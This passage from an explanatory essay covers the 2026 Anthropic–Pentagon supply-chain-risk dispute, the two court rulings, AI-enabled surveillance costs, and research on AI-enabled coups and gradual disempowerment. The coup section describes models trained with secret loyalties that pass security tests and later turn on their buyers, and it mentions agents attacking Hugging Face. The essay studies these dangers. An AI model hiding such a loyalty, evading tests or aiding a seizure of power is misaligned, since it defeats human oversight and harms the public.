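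On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to keep sabotaged technology out of military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that the government needs it.

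Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that depended on it six months to do so. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal papers on 3 March. The following morning Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Amodei, emailed him a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

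OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of Trump's order. Sam Altman said the deal banned domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force, but the terms OpenAI published allowed use for all lawful purposes and tied these limits largely to existing law and Pentagon policy. Amodei told his employees that the deal's safeguards were "safety theater". Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems.

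### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts, because the government had relied on two laws that define a supply chain risk differently.

| | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An adversary | Any person |
| What they might do to a system | Sabotage it, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage it, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
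| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, 25 September 2026 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin held that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier but had broken the law by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. Michael's memo counted against the government because he had written that the risk grew when Anthropic began "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government had also acted without giving Anthropic a chance to respond, and section 3252 does not allow a ban on contractors' unrelated business. Lin rejected a further claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers.

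Michael had warned in the memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. The evidence before Lin was that Anthropic could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new version first. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

The judges in Washington reached the opposite result, two to one. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but thought the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority considered training Claude to refuse certain tasks a form of manipulation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation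 Upheld* (2026) adds that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the installed model, but the majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her reading seems more sensible than the majority's. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the majority's definition could cover them all. The Pentagon must also find that milder measures would not be enough, but its tests of each new version were already a milder measure.

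The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but other agencies can still use it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the court would probably grant the request, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive.

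### An elected government or a private veto

The only outside brief supporting the government in Washington came from the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to Trump. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* summarises the brief's argument that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier that can withhold important technology endangers operations even if it intends no sabotage.

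This argument is serious because voters can remove a president and Congress can ban a weapon, but the public can't vote out Amodei. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to activate his company's Starlink internet service near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. People who are glad that Anthropic refused to help with mass surveillance might feel differently about an owner who refused to help defend an ally. Michael said in a court declaration that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the bans. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any say in operations beyond its usage policy. Still, commanders shouldn't have to wait for a company's permission.

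But a company's refusal to sell is a veto only if the customer has no other supplier. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many others, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to one. Companies refuse to sell things on moral grounds without anyone thinking that they govern the country. In 2016, for example, Pfizer stopped American prisons from buying its drugs for executions, and states that wanted to carry out executions looked for other suppliers and methods. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in its request for a rehearing, argued that the ruling left American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

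A Lawfare analysis accepts that Claude raised real questions about a supplier's reliability but finds serious legal problems with Trump and Hegseth's response. That seems right. The Pentagon could have protected its authority over military operations by ending the contract, without threatening the rest of Anthropic's business. The company feared it would lose several billion dollars in 2026 as a result. The government's argument would be stronger if one company's models were so far ahead that the Pentagon could not manage without them. Even then, it would be better for Congress to decide which uses to allow.

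Anthropic's limit on weapons might also achieve less than it appears to if officers have to approve targets too quickly to examine them. The Straits Times warns that an illusion of human control can be more dangerous than having clearly none.

### What the law lets a state find out

The law permits a good deal, so "all lawful uses" is less reassuring than it sounds. A Pentagon directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't ban fully autonomous ones. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that the police generally need a warrant to get records of a person's movements from a phone company, but American agencies have bought similar location data from commercial brokers without one. Executive branch lawyers usually decide first whether such a practice is legal, often in secret, and the people it affects may never find out.

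Surveillance used to take a lot of work. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff and well over 150,000 informers to watch 16 million people. If an agency today collected 10,000 words a day about each of 340 million Americans, from public posts and purchased records, a language model would have to read nearly 4.9 million tokens a year per person, at about four tokens for every three words. At 10 cents per million tokens, that would cost about 49 cents a person, or $165 million a year for the whole country, which is less than the maximum value of Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon. The model would make many mistakes, but an agency looking for people to question might accept them.

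China shows where this can lead. In 2019 Human Rights Watch examined an app that police used in the Xinjiang region, where the state has detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. The system behind the app flagged people for things like using too much electricity. Martin Beraja and colleagues found in *AI-tocracy* (2023) that local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases made later unrest less likely.

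Amodei was therefore right that the law has fallen behind. But a supplier's policy is a poor substitute for a better law, because the government can buy from another supplier. Anthropic's ban also protects only Americans, and its policy expressly allows the analysis of foreign intelligence.

### Soldiers who can refuse

On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the troops were reluctant to use force, and enough lawmakers got inside to vote, 190 to 0, to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it gave some of the credit for that vote to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

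Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry about a president whose soldiers have no such reluctance. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), they start from the fact that anyone seizing power has needed other people to fight, run the offices and keep the plan secret. Any of these people can refuse. Once AI can do their work, a very small group might take over even an established democracy. They describe three ways this could happen:

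- A head of state or military leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him.
- The head of an AI company, or somebody else with access to its training process, gives its models a secret loyalty. Military robots pass every security test and later turn on the government that bought them. The models might also pass the loyalty on to the next models they help build.
- A few people keep the most capable AI to themselves and use its skill in planning, persuasion, hacking or weapons design to gain power until nobody can stop them.

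Replacing people with obedient machines can make a plot more likely to succeed. Suppose a plot needs all of 20 commanders, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of refusing. The chance that they all cooperate is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. If machines replace 15 of them, the chance that the other five all cooperate is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. Real commanders watch one another, so one refusal can encourage others. Replacing most of them would remove that effect too.

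The paper supports both sides of the Anthropic dispute. An army of machines that accepted any order its commander called lawful would be close to the first scenario. Michael said he feared a supplier hiding unwanted behaviour in a model, and the second scenario is a more extreme version of that. The Pentagon had no evidence that Anthropic had done this, but testing cannot rule it out for any neural network, including models from OpenAI, Google or xAI.

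### How much the old check was worth

One could reply that soldiers have often been a weak check. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion in Poland told his roughly 500 men to shoot Jewish women, children and old people, and said that those who did not feel up to it could step out. About a dozen stepped out at first. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, and about half succeeded. An AI that reliably refused illegal orders could be a better safeguard than most people. Davidson and colleagues would largely agree, since they want developers to train models to refuse to help with a coup, even if the head of the company orders it.

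Nobody yet knows how to make such refusals reliable, and only some of OpenAI's agents refused to attack Hugging Face. A coup is also hard to define in advance. If two candidates both claim to have won an election, each will call the other's orders illegal, and whoever wrote the model's rules may already have decided which one it obeys. Such rules would be safer if they required the model to follow the courts and, when in doubt, to do nothing, because a model that acted, for example by arresting a president, would take the decision away from people.

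A more basic objection is that no existing AI could replace an army, because robots cannot yet do most of what an infantry soldier does. But a ruler could replace the clerks, analysts and censors first, and software is improving fastest at those jobs. Waiting for better robots would also raise Collingridge's problem of acting too late.

Besides refusals, the paper recommends that developers let outsiders audit models for secret loyalties and share their most capable systems with several independent parties. It also recommends that governments set principles for their own use of AI, supervise developers more closely and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. Sharing is risky because a model that can help others defend themselves against a coup may also help criminals break into a hospital's computer systems, which is a reason to share with courts, legislatures and rival agencies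 before sharing with everyone. The Pentagon already buys from several companies, but this offers little protection if every contract requires the same obedience.

### Should people hand over some decisions?

One way to stop people misusing an obedient AI is to make it less dependent on them. Human rulers take bribes, start wars and favour their friends, and software might apply the law more evenly than officials do, as Sparks and Jayaram argued. A sufficiently capable system might also notice dangers that no official could. But if people could not overrule such a system, it would be their master even if it treated them well, and they could hardly check whether its intentions were good.

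In November 2026 Axios reported that some people inside Anthropic thought sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over decisions that humans now make. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) describes the argument that followed. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He wrote on 25 November that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". Axios stood by its report, which was about views inside the company and covered Anthropic's response at length. Earlier that month, Altman had told a conference that gradually handing over society's future to AI was a "terrible idea".

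Amodei said Axios had blurred the difference between letting AI govern and letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" because they talked about human control while building much the same products as everyone else. He has a point, though Anthropic also makes money by automating work. Castro suggests that the executives' views may differ less than their language.

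The distinction between governing and doing a task is useful but does not always hold. Assessing a welfare application is a task, and for the applicant it is also a decision by her government. If officials delegated thousands of such tasks to AI, it could end up doing most of the governing without anyone having decided that it should. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this could happen without a coup or an AI rebellion. Governments listen to people partly because they need their taxes, labour and military service, and AI could reduce that need. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that within 20 years people will not understand the systems that run finance and politics.

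Whether people can take a decision back from a machine is a better test than whether the decision counts as a task. A city that lets software assess welfare applications can go back to caseworkers, as Amsterdam did, but only while it still employs people who know how to do the job. Going back would be much harder for a military that had replaced its soldiers with machines, particularly if the machines obeyed the person everyone else wanted to remove.

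### Whose agency?

On 16 November the European Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics advisers published a joint statement on AI. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) lists their four recommendations: keep the rules strong, match the pace of development and deployment to the danger, build an independent capacity to evaluate models, and create an ecosystem for safety and continuous learning. The second would give public authorities a say in that pace, which AI companies have mostly decided for themselves, as OpenAI did when it paused its training. The advisers want stronger testing and safeguards for uses of AI that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse. They also call for protecting human agency and "meaningful human oversight".

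DG Humana, a non-profit institute, asks whose agency they mean. It imagines a clerk in a housing office who has 40 minutes to review a computer's ranking of 200 applicants, or 12 seconds each. The clerk can move a name up or down but cannot see what the ranking left out, and an applicant cannot explain her situation to the clerk. Protecting the clerk's right to overrule the computer would do very little for the applicant.

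The American dispute has a similar gap, because the people whom an agency might use AI to watch were not parties to either case. Lawyers represented the Pentagon, which wanted to decide how to use Claude, and Anthropic, which wanted to be able to refuse. The people who might be watched had to rely on groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology, which asked to file a brief supporting Anthropic in their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). If an agency did start watching them, they couldn't challenge it in court until they found out about it.
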